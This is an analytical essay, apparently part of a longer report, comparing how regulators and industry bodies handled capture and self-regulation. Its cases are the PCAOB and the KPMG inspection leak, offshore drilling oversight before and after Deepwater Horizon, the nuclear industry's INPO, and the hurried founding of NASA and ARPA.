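### Small fines and leaked inspection plans

The early PCAOB was much tougher in its reports than in its penalties. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated in 2019 that inspectors had found 808 seriously defective audits by the US Big Four firms, while the board had fined those firms a total of $6.5 million in more than sixteen years. The board first fined one of them in December 2007, when Deloitte paid $1 million.

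Many deficient audits don't deserve a fine, but $6.5 million is negligible for firms with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. The board later showed it could demand much more when it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million in 2024 over cheating on internal training exams.

The low early fines may reflect delays as well as leniency. The law requires the PCAOB to keep its cases confidential until it settles or finally decides them. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in March 2026 that firms therefore "slow roll" cases to postpone publicity for years, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). Even a regulator with no sympathy for the industry would face these delays.

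The KPMG leak is much clearer evidence of influence. KPMG had been doing badly in inspections, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of the firm. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Over the next two years, KPMG got later lists through two other PCAOB employees, one who soon joined the firm and another who wanted to. KPMG partners used the lists to have colleagues recheck the chosen audits and improve the paperwork before inspectors saw it. The firm discovered the scheme in early 2017, reported it and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered exam cheating by its auditors.

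A leaked inspection plan makes the deficiency rate useless as a measure of the firm's other work. If KPMG fixed 50 audits because inspectors were coming, its clients could learn nothing from the rate about the hundreds of others. KPMG could undermine the inspections through a few people from the board who had a job at the firm or hoped for one, without persuading the board to weaken a rule.

The prospect of a job in industry can also make officials stricter. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on cases about misleading accounts. On average, the results fit the theory that lawyers pursue cases vigorously to show future employers their skill. That theory applies less well to inspectors, because it is harder for outsiders to credit their findings to one person.

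The PCAOB can hardly avoid hiring former auditors, because people who have never done an audit would struggle to recognize a bad one. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits the profession's influence on the board itself. Only two of the five members may be or have been certified public accountants, and an accountant who becomes chairman must have been out of practice for at least five years.

### Attempts to abolish or shrink the board

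In May 2025 the House voted to move the PCAOB's duties to the SEC, in the same budget bill that would have capped the Office of Financial Research's levy. The provision failed in the Senate after the parliamentarian ruled that it broke the special rules for budget bills. The Canadian Accountant calls it a "serious attempt" to abolish the PCAOB.

The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, so it could shrink the board without Congress. It cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million, and reduced pay by 52 percent for the chairman and 42 percent for the other members. Staffing fell by about 5 percent. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins called the fee that funds the board a tax on public companies and brokers, and said that regulators must avoid excessive burdens on business.

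The SEC then named Demetrios Logothetis as the board's new chairman (SEC, 2026). He had retired from EY in 2019 and so met the five-year rule. His career gave him detailed knowledge of large audits, but he spent most of it in the industry he now regulates. In June the board proposed dropping some quality control standards it had adopted in 2024 (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). One of them required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems. Without it, each firm would do more of that checking itself, a small step back towards self-review. In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

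Industry capture alone does not explain some of the other changes. Logothetis wants a permanent inspection program for brokerages' auditors, whose inspection results are much worse than the Big Four's. A council that will advise on modernizing inspections includes the chief auditor of Canada's audit regulator. The SEC has also set up its own enforcement group to investigate auditors, and the National Law Review suggests that this group may take over the PCAOB's leading role. The confidentiality rule does not bind the SEC, so cases could become public sooner than before if the SEC pursues them with enough staff. Otherwise, the PCAOB's enforcement work could fade without Congress voting to end it.

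### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

MMS had problems with staff conduct well before the oil spill. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favored clients, and used drugs and had sex with energy company employees, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). Much of this involved a revenue office near Denver that collected royalties in oil and gas instead of cash and then sold the fuel. Its staff negotiated with energy companies every day, and some came to behave like traders rather than officials.

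In May 2010 the inspector general published an investigation of the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where safety inspectors had accepted hunting trips, fishing trips and football tickets from companies they regulated. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company.

A regulator who retired from MMS shortly before the disaster writes on his blog, Bud's Offshore Energy, that attacks on his former colleagues are malicious. He says the inspectors, engineers and scientists were "100% committed" to safety and notes that they took risks when they flew to offshore platforms. He is right that a scandal in a royalty office is weak evidence about rig inspectors in general, but Lake Charles shows that his description did not fit all of them.

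The Gulf of Mexico also had very few inspectors. An Interior Department review in September 2010 counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities there, compared with five for 23 facilities off the Pacific coast. Even a completely honest Gulf inspector would have had more than 50 facilities to cover, on average.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling for BP, exploded in the Gulf, killing 11 people and releasing almost 5 million barrels of oil over three months. The national commission that investigated the disaster concluded that combining leasing and safety had led to "a confusion of goals" that weakened MMS and made it more open to outside pressure (quoted in Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*).

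The head of MMS resigned in May 2010, less than a year after taking the job. In June the Interior Department renamed the agency the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement and put Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, in charge. Under Bromwich, inspectors could not deal with a company that had employed them in the previous two years. The revenue office was separated from the bureau in October, but the interim bureau remained responsible for both leasing and safety for another year.

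In October 2011 the department divided what remained into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leases tracts and reviews environmental effects, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which inspects and enforces. The oil industry had meanwhile founded its own safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety.

### The safety bureau after the split

BSEE had a narrower mandate than MMS, but for years it used many of the same procedures. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that BSEE still investigated accidents under policies from before Deepwater Horizon. These policies did not require staff to plan an investigation or check the quality of its results. The bureau also had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine, so companies could not tell what to expect from one case to the next.

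The old conflict between oil production and environmental protection partly returned inside the new bureau. In 2011 BSEE had its regional environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters, so that regional managers could not put production ahead of environmental concerns. In February 2015 it made the staff report to the regional directors again. GAO found no explanation for the reversal in the bureau's planning documents.

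Keeping experienced staff at a distance also causes problems. Reformers have reason to distrust people who worked for a captured agency, but those people may be the only ones who know how to do the job. In 2012 BSEE began designing a way to identify high-risk platforms, but it halted the trial in 2016 because the risk model was not useful enough and the instructions were unclear. GAO reported that headquarters had not made good use of advice from regional staff who had done similar inspections. The problem went beyond this trial, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*.

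GAO added the offshore restructuring to its High-Risk List in February 2017 and removed it in 2021. By then BSEE's director, Scott Angelle, had led a program of more than 180 reforms, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. BSEE carried out all the recommendations from 2016, though some took until 2020 or 2021. The new bureau needed about ten years to fix procedures that investigators had criticized soon after the spill.

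The High-Risk List measures how well an agency manages its work, not how strict its rules are. In 2016 BSEE had issued new rules for keeping wells under control. In 2019, also under Angelle, it loosened them, for example by dropping its plan to approve the outside organizations that check safety equipment, but it left about 80 percent of the provisions unchanged. The Biden administration tightened the rules again in 2023, and in February 2026 the Interior Department proposed easing some reporting requirements. Companies would no longer have to send failure reports to the government if they already send them to an outside body that it has designated, according to PolicyRisk's *Interior Dept. Cuts Oil Drilling Paperwork* (2026). This would reduce paperwork, but government engineers would depend more on the outside body to notice a pattern of failing equipment.

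The longest record of weak enforcement concerns abandoned equipment. By 2024 more than three quarters of the idle and end-of-lease equipment in the Gulf was overdue for removal or sealing, including over 2,700 wells and 500 platforms, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* (2024). GAO blamed this partly on BSEE. The bureau and its predecessors have also let companies leave 97 percent of decommissioned pipelines on the seabed since the 1960s, according to LegiStorm's *Updated Regulations Needed to Improve Pipeline Oversight and Decommissioning*, although the law allows this only as an exception. Regulators were granting the exception before MMS existed and continued after the split, so mission confusion at MMS cannot be the main explanation. Companies avoid a large expense by leaving pipelines in place, and regulators face no immediate scandal for allowing it.

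The United States has not had another offshore blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, but this is weak evidence that the split improved safety. One such disaster occurred during MMS's 28 years. If the annual risk had stayed at 1 in 28, the country would still have had a 56 percent chance of avoiding another for the next 16 years.

### Putting leasing and safety back together

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that restored part of MMS by merging BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* explains that the revenue office will stay separate to avoid a conflict between regulating drilling and collecting money from it.

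The department argues that the two bureaus duplicated management, computer systems and support staff, and that reviews traced the disaster mainly to the companies' mistakes, not to the way MMS was organized. The second argument is weak because, although the companies did make the fatal mistakes on the rig, a safety regulator exists to catch such mistakes, and the national commission found that MMS's mixture of missions made it worse at catching them.

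The claim that separation had drawbacks is stronger. Bud's Offshore Energy (2026), which supports the merger, calls dividing closely related work "a significant safety risk factor". If one bureau approves a company's exploration plan and another approves its well, each may assume that the other has checked a hazard. But according to Petroleum News, an outside academy that reviewed BSEE supported keeping it independent and recommended a procedure for settling disagreements with BOEM. The department could have tried that procedure before a full merger.

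Walter Cruickshank, who worked for offshore regulators for more than forty years, told Northey and Stevenson that giving safety its own bureau put a safety official in the regular meetings of department heads. Before that, safety had come up mostly after accidents. He thinks a merged agency could give safety the same prominence if its leaders want to. He is probably right, but the separate bureau kept a safety official in those meetings even when leaders had other priorities.

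The current leaders have other priorities. The law now requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). The new agency must also oversee a first generation of seabed mines. The combined staff of the two bureaus has fallen from 1,500 under President Biden to about 1,000, and the administration has proposed cutting it to 874. The head of BSEE's Alaska office warned that he had too few people to keep up with the planned drilling, and was later on leave (Bikales and Lefebvre, 2026, *Alaska offshore oil safety regulator on leave after warning of staffing shortfall*). Cruickshank notes that the workload will depend on how many companies want to drill.

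The order cites about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, or roughly nine for each of the nearly 1,300 structures offshore, but it does not indicate how thorough they were. In June 2026, a month before the merger, GAO named oil and gas oversight and workforce planning as the two areas where the Interior Department most needed to act.

Industry lobbyists deny that they pushed for the merger, although the National Ocean Industries Association, the offshore industry's trade group, welcomed it. Matt Giacona's career is more direct evidence of industry influence. He lobbied for the association until March 2025, when he took a senior post at BOEM, which he later led. For *He Lobbied For Offshore Oil Drillers* (2025), Public Domain obtained text messages in which a Chevron lobbyist asked him for a meeting about wildlife protections in the Gulf. He declined because he had not finished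 his ethics checks, but put her in touch with his chief of staff, who arranged for Chevron to meet other senior officials. Agencies should listen to companies, which have a legitimate interest in such rules, but few environmental groups are able to contact a regulator by text message as Chevron's lobbyist did.

Giacona became the acting head of the merged agency. By late August he was about to leave for Halliburton, according to *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026). Halliburton had supplied the cement for the well that blew out in 2010. Cruickshank, who worked with Giacona briefly, was impressed by him and said he had a good reputation among BOEM's staff, so his moves do not prove that he made bad decisions, but they show that separating the offices did little to distance their leaders from the industry.

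### Which protections lasted

The PCAOB ended self-review for listed companies' auditors, and Congress would have to pass a law to bring it back. The division between offshore leasing and safety rested on an order from one Interior secretary, so a later secretary could reverse it without Congress. Reformers who want a separation to last should therefore put it in a statute. Even a statute that protects a regulator's existence can't guarantee that the people in charge will use its powers. The SEC has been able to cut the PCAOB's budget and replace its members while the law barely changed.

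Splitting up MMS addressed a conflict between its missions that affected even officials with no ties to the industry. Keeping the revenue office separate still removes part of that conflict. The PCAOB never had this conflict, because it earns nothing from the audits it inspects. KPMG still obtained its inspection plans, because even with a clear mandate, the PCAOB had employees who wanted better jobs.

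Neither reform could remove the need for people with industry experience. A government could reduce the risk of industry influence with higher pay, its own training program and longer waits before inspectors join companies they have inspected. But higher pay costs more, long waiting periods can put off good applicants, and people who train entirely inside government may know less about how companies hide problems. Bromwich's rule had fewer drawbacks because it let the bureau hire from oil companies but kept new inspectors off work involving their old employers. It did not cover future employers, which were the problem at both KPMG and Lake Charles.

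## The nuclear industry's own inspection body after Three Mile Island

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. INPO borrows many of its inspectors from the companies that pay for it, whereas the reforms of auditing and offshore drilling tried to make inspectors more independent of the companies they inspect.

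### Why the utilities founded it

Before Three Mile Island, the industry had run reactors for a combined 400 years without a major accident, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a talk by a former utility executive. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the main study of INPO, describes how the accident transformed the industry. Officials told Rees that each utility used to behave like an "island unto itself", a remark quoted in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill.

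Three Mile Island showed the utilities that one company's mistakes could ruin all of them. Wallace counts 100 planned plants that were cancelled afterwards, although rising construction costs probably contributed. If the country's 104 reactors in 2010 all carried the same risk, 98 percent of the accident risk facing a utility that owned two would have come from plants it did not run. The Price-Anderson Act also made reactor owners help pay for damage from one another's accidents (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987, *Preparing for the Improbable*). A well-run utility therefore had a strong financial interest in how other utilities trained their operators.

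The utilities also wanted to avoid stricter federal rules. But the president's commission on the accident recommended both strict government standards and an industry body that would set and police its own "standards of excellence". INPO was therefore never meant to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's reactor regulator.

### Inspections and grades

The spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how INPO's inspections worked in 2010. About 20 people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site watching operators handle simulated emergencies, among other things, and then a week or two on review. INPO avoided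 checklists because a plant can complete every form and still be badly run.

INPO then graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 percent of plants got a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. INPO then congratulated the plants with a 1 at a larger dinner. Other utilities could also lend staff to help a struggling plant.

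Plants with good grades also paid lower premiums to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer the utilities own together. A utility that left INPO would have had to prove to NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried.

INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. It matched the industry's salaries, which a government agency usually cannot do. But it had no legal authority over the utilities, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) noted. If it found serious problems at a plant, it told the NRC, which could order the plant to close.

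### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of this system came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board. The letter is in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and told the company's chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5. Pate warned the chief executive again in letters and at a private meeting, and in late 1986 the grade improved to 4. The NRC also criticized the plant's management in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive that November.

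None of this was enough. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers saw operators sleeping on duty and told the managers, who did not fix the problem. The engineers then told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987.

The spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted this order. In his letter, Pate instead attributed it to the reports of sleeping operators, even though he had every reason to claim credit for INPO. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also cites inattentive operators, and managers who failed to identify and correct the problem. The commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom was still operating more than a year after it first received one.

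INPO had more influence once the plant was closed, because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart it. At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a panel of five industry people to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 Pate told the board committee that the company's approach to running its nuclear plants had not fundamentally changed. In September the company told the NRC that the problems were mainly at the plant, not at headquarters, but the NRC did not accept this. INPO's next inspection resulted in another rating of 5. When the inspectors reported their findings in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganized. Pate commented that "a reorganization solves few problems", particularly if the same people move to new positions.

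In December the company at first refused to let INPO see its internal investigation, then gave in. Witnesses had described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. Pate pointed out that the company had removed operators and the plant manager but apparently nobody at headquarters. He asked it to send his letter to the NRC chairman, the plant's co-owners and NEIL. On 29 January 1988 the company told the NRC that its top managers accepted full responsibility, and several executives eventually lost their jobs.

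INPO identified the decline of the Peach Bottom plant more than two years before the shutdown, which shows that it was good at finding trouble. But peer pressure did not make the company fix the plant while it was still earning money. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Closure therefore cost at least 200 times as much as the fine, and only the government could order it.

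### How much credit INPO deserves

Nuclear plants improved after 1979. The spill commission reports that they became more efficient and had significantly fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. These shutdowns are a useful measure of safety because they usually mean something has gone wrong, and they stress the equipment. The commission also says that "collective radiation accident rates" fell to a sixth of their level in the 1980s, which probably refers to workers' total radiation dose, one of the measures INPO tracks.

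Unexpected shutdowns are also expensive. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told E&E News that recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million. Utilities therefore had a reason to prevent them even without pressure from INPO. Researchers at MIT modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

It is difficult to separate INPO's influence from everything else that changed. The NRC tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Researchers could compare auditors that the PCAOB inspected with others it could not inspect, but every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there is no similar comparison group of American plants. Place himself said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' own teams deserve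 most of the credit.

A change in ownership may also have improved safety. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. These companies were not paid regulated prices, so they lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped. Some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to keep reactors running. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved more at the plants that were sold than at those that were not. The sold plants had fewer fires, emergency shutdowns and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, according to Hausman's summary for LSE (2014). She cautioned that the estimates were noisy because such events are rare.

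Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was statistically insignificant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman published a reply, so the size of the effect remains in dispute. Even her original result would do little to weaken the case that INPO's early work helped, because the plant sales came too late to explain improvements in the 1980s. INPO also inspected both groups of plants, so comparing them cannot measure INPO's effect.

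INPO probably contributed to the improvement, since its inspectors found real problems and spread solutions between companies that had hardly spoken to each other before. Nobody has shown how much it contributed.

### Secrecy and the corrosion at Davis-Besse

INPO shows its assessments only to the utilities' chief executives and plant managers. When it shares a lesson with other plants, it removes the name of the site where the problem occurred. This secrecy probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspections are any good.

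Public Citizen, a watchdog group, made a rare comparison of 56 secret INPO reports with the NRC's public reports on the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas it evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that the NRC had apparently neither investigated some of these problems nor told the public about them. This is good evidence that INPO's inspections were thorough, but it also means that people living near the plants did not learn what the industry knew. The Union of Concerned Scientists, however, has argued that INPO and the NRC sometimes inspected plants without enough rigor, and that INPO has a conflict of interest because the industry funds it.

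In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the steel vessel around the reactor. Cooling water had leaked through cracks and evaporated, leaving behind the boric acid it contained to help control the reactor. In one place, less than half an inch of metal remained. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant postpone the shutdown needed to inspect for cracks.

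The NRC had rated Davis-Besse "green", meaning that the plant fully met its performance objectives. A speaker at a later U.S. House hearing called these ratings "entirely wrong". INPO's grades for the plant are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were more accurate. But the corrosion developed over several years, so INPO very likely carried out regular inspections during that time, and they did not stop it.

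INPO was more candid afterwards, at least in private. It told utilities in a report that Davis-Besse had put production ahead of safety and that other plants might have the same problem, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). The public learned of this only because someone leaked the report to the New York Times.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the spill commission recommended that the oil industry create its own version of INPO. Both industries use complex technology, face rare but catastrophic accidents, and employ experts the government cannot afford to hire. The commission insisted that the new body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), because API lobbies for the industry and had opposed stricter safety rules, but API then set up the safety body itself, as the Center for Offshore Safety.

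In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, were still recommending an independent organization with no lobbying role. Their report said that the center could become that organization if it separated from API, and that every company working offshore should have to join, according to WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further*. The center's director replied in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016) that he would love everyone to be a member and that non-members could already use its safety practices. A company therefore gives up little by staying outside.

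Bud's Offshore Energy, the former regulator's blog, credits the center with strengthening companies' safety management and sharing lessons, but says it has not collected enough data to assess offshore safety. A later National Academies study counted the center's creation among several strong improvements since 2010. Safety+Health reported that the study also found "little evidence" that the industry was working together on safety culture.

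API's control is only part of the explanation, because oil companies also had weaker reasons than nuclear utilities to police one another:

- **Competition.** Most nuclear utilities in 1979 sold power at regulated prices and had few secrets to protect from each other. Oil companies compete, and inspectors borrowed from a rival might see valuable technology. Executives also worried that cooperation could lead to antitrust claims.
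- **Variety.** Nuclear inspectors visited fewer than 70 fixed sites with a small number of designs. Drilling rigs move between wells with different depths and geology, and several contractors may share the work on each one.
- **Shared losses.** BP was rich enough to pay enormous sums for its own spill. Its rivals suffered when the government restricted drilling, but they could expect to return to work, whereas the nuclear industry went decades without a new plant licence.

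The government could have made up for some of these differences. It owns the oil and gas under federal waters, and the commission suggested that the government could require companies to join a safety institute before drilling there.

### When self-regulation works

Peer pressure can work without much formal punishment. The chemical industry started a safety program called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India. The program can expel companies that break its rules, but the spill commission cites research suggesting that informal pressure from other executives has mattered more.

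This kind of pressure is much less reliable without a regulator behind it, as two voluntary programs show. Neither had anything like the NRC's power to close Peach Bottom. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. Its chairman ended the program in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to mortgages. Electric utilities promised to manage toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

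INPO faces a similar problem now that the NRC plans fewer government inspections. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, has justified the plans by citing the industry's strong safety culture, E&E News reported in April 2026. Even if he is right that INPO's inspections are more intrusive than the NRC's, a company that ignores INPO has less to fear when the NRC inspects less often.

New companies are also less willing to take part. Of nine companies in a government program to test advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the others, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Many of these firms have yet to build a reactor, so they have no plants that another company's accident could close. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor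 and at what price, so they may persuade these firms to cooperate later.

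## NASA and ARPA after Sputnik

NASA is probably the most admired agency built in haste. It opened in October 1958, less than a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and landed a crew on the Moon in 1969. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon created earlier in 1958, later funded the computer network that grew into the internet. Both agencies' job was to build things or pay others to build them, and unlike INPO, they did not have to inspect anyone.

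### From Sputnik to October 1958

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957 and a second satellite, carrying a dog, a month later. The United States planned to launch its own satellite on Vanguard, a new rocket that the Naval Research Laboratory was developing. On 6 December the first complete Vanguard rose about a yard above its launch pad, fell back and exploded, according to a NASA history of the early space age.

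The Army did better, using the Jupiter-C, a rocket that had already flown. On 8 November 1957 the Defense Department had authorized the Army to prepare a satellite, Explorer 1, as a backup. It reached orbit twelve weeks later, on the night of 31 January 1958, before either NASA or ARPA existed.

Donald Quarles, a Pentagon official, told senators that in retrospect the Army should have had the job from 1955. Vanguard's director said his own project could have beaten Sputnik if it had been a higher priority. Both men had reputations to protect, but both explanations imply that the government had made poor use of teams it already had.

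The Defense Department set up ARPA on 7 February to run its space and missile defense research. That month the White House was still deciding who should run a civilian space program, and one of its advisers, S. Paul Johnston, compared four options. He thought a new agency would take too long. The Atomic Energy Commission had support in Congress but no experience with space. ARPA could start with little new legislation, but military secrecy might hamper scientists. That left the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian agency that had researched flight for more than forty years. President Eisenhower chose it on 5 March.

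Officials then wrote the bill in four weeks, because Eisenhower wanted Congress to have it before the Easter recess. They did not show it to the Defense Department until the end of March, according to an administrative history of NASA's first years (NASA 2023). The drafters of the Homeland Security Act worked in a similar rush, but they knew little about the agencies they were merging. The space bill's drafters included NACA's lawyer, Paul Dembling, who tried to "write around" every restriction that had hampered NACA. Congress was also well prepared, because a Senate subcommittee had already held twenty days of hearings on satellites and missiles.

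Eisenhower signed the law on 29 July, and NASA opened on 1 October. The law let NASA's head hire up to 260 people outside the normal civil service pay rules, most of them for up to $19,000 a year, when the top regular grade paid $17,500. This exemption covered the posts hardest to fill, whereas the disputed personnel clause in the Homeland Security Act covered a whole department.

### What NASA inherited

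NACA began in 1915 with a budget of $5,000 and hired one clerk. By 1958 it had about 8,000 employees, an annual appropriation of $117 million, and three large laboratories and two test sites, together worth $300 million. Some of its wind tunnels were among the best in the world. NASA took over all of this overnight, and the administrative history calls the new agency "virtually identical" to the NACA of the day before.

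The table lists the main transfers. Its figures come from NASA's administrative history, except those in the last row, which come from the U.S. Army's *SMDC History* (2014).

| Source | Date | What NASA received |
|---|---|---|
| NACA | 1 October 1958 | 7,966 employees and all its laboratories |
| ARPA and Air Force projects | 1 October 1958 | $117 million for Moon probes, satellites and rocket engines |
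| Vanguard | November 1958 | 148 employees and about $25 million |
| Other Navy space scientists | 28 December 1958 | 46 employees |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) | 31 December 1958 | About 2,300 contractor employees |
| Army rocket team at Huntsville, Alabama | 1 July 1960 | 4,670 employees, with $100 million of buildings and equipment |

At the end of 1958 NASA had 8,420 employees of its own, only about 450 more than had come from NACA.

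The Army team in the last row worked under Wernher von Braun, the German engineer whose group had launched Explorer 1. NASA asked for about half of his division in October 1958. The Army replied that breaking up the team would damage national defense, and leaked the request to the Baltimore Sun. NASA at first got only JPL, which the California Institute of Technology ran for the Army. It had to wait until 1960 for von Braun, who brought the Saturn rocket program, the basis of the later Moon rocket.

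According to Kraemer's *Organizing for Exploration*, NASA had more than 16,000 employees at the end of 1960, and 82 percent of them worked at the old NACA laboratories or in von Braun's organization. She also writes that a little over 80 percent of NASA's engineers and scientists in the 1960s and 1970s had experience in these older organizations. That figure is harder to believe for the later years, because NASA had 34,300 employees by 1965 and only about 13,000 people had come from those organizations.

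NASA inherited little experience in managing large contracts, because NACA had done almost all its research in its own laboratories. NASA borrowed what it lacked from the military, including purchasing rules and experienced officers. Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile program, became the director of Apollo, the program to land people on the Moon.

NASA's financial management was weaker. NACA's staff knew its financial management had not kept up with its spending, and proposed a comptroller who would report directly to the head of the new agency. NASA's first head, Keith Glennan, accepted the idea but dropped it when the man he wanted as head of administration objected. The administrative history suggests that financial management then became a "soft spot", and that more attention at the start might have prevented later problems. But unlike UKHSA,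 NASA started with an organization that Congress trusted to handle money carefully.

### How ARPA lost its first job

*DARPA's 60-Year Space Adventure* (Defense Media Network) calls ARPA the country's first real space agency. Its other two assignments were missile defense and detecting nuclear tests. The Pentagon at first expected ARPA to last only a year. ARPA ran its projects through the Army, Navy and Air Force, which acted as its contractors and disliked the arrangement. *Creating the Needed Interface* (Telepolis) reports that their objections led the Pentagon to put ARPA under a new director of defense research instead of directly under the secretary of defense.

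ARPA got a lot done in those months. It funded the work that turned von Braun's plans for a giant booster into hardware, according to *Aerospace Alphabet*, a chapter on the origins of the Saturn rocket. A 1975 study quoted in SpaceNews found that almost all of NASA's program for the 1960s was "on paper in ARPA" by the fall of 1958.

ARPA then lost most of this work. NASA took the Moon probes and several satellites when it opened, and by 1960 ARPA had also lost most of its other space projects. About half of ARPA's staff left for NASA or the military services, according to Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*. ARPA's first director, Roy Johnson, had proposed a budget of $500 million for his last year. His successor, Austin Betts, had to spend his time making peace with the services. In an interview published by the Department of Defense, Betts recalled that ARPA's opponents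 "would like to have it go away", and that he assured all three services that ARPA was not trying to take over their programs. His account shows that ARPA was unpopular, but not that anyone had a definite plan to close it.

Jack Ruina, who succeeded Betts, said in the Department of Defense's *Dr. Jack Ruina* that he found the agency's duties clear and its "hectic" period over. Missile defense became ARPA's largest program of the 1960s. The agency also started AGILE, a program for the war in Vietnam. *DARPA*, an anniversary publication about the agency, describes AGILE as largely naive and poorly managed. In 1962, ARPA opened a small office for computing research under J. C. R. Licklider. He wanted people to work with computers interactively and share information over networks, at a time when most users saw computers as calculating machines. His office's ideas led to the ARPANET, the forerunner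 of the internet.

People who admire ARPA, now called DARPA, usually have in mind the organization that grew out of this period. It is small, has no laboratories, and relies on program managers who each choose a promising idea, find outside researchers to pursue it, and stop the work if it fails. Van Atta writes that the government designed ARPA from the start to be different from the services' research organizations. This is partly true, since it never had laboratories or belonged to a service. But in 1958 ARPA mainly managed large, urgent rocket and satellite projects, and it was not founded to work on computer networks. Herbert York, its first chief scientist, later said that losing the space program "left room" for everything that followed, including the internet. ARPA therefore began the work that made it famous only after about four years and the loss of its main task.

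### Failures, duplication and cost

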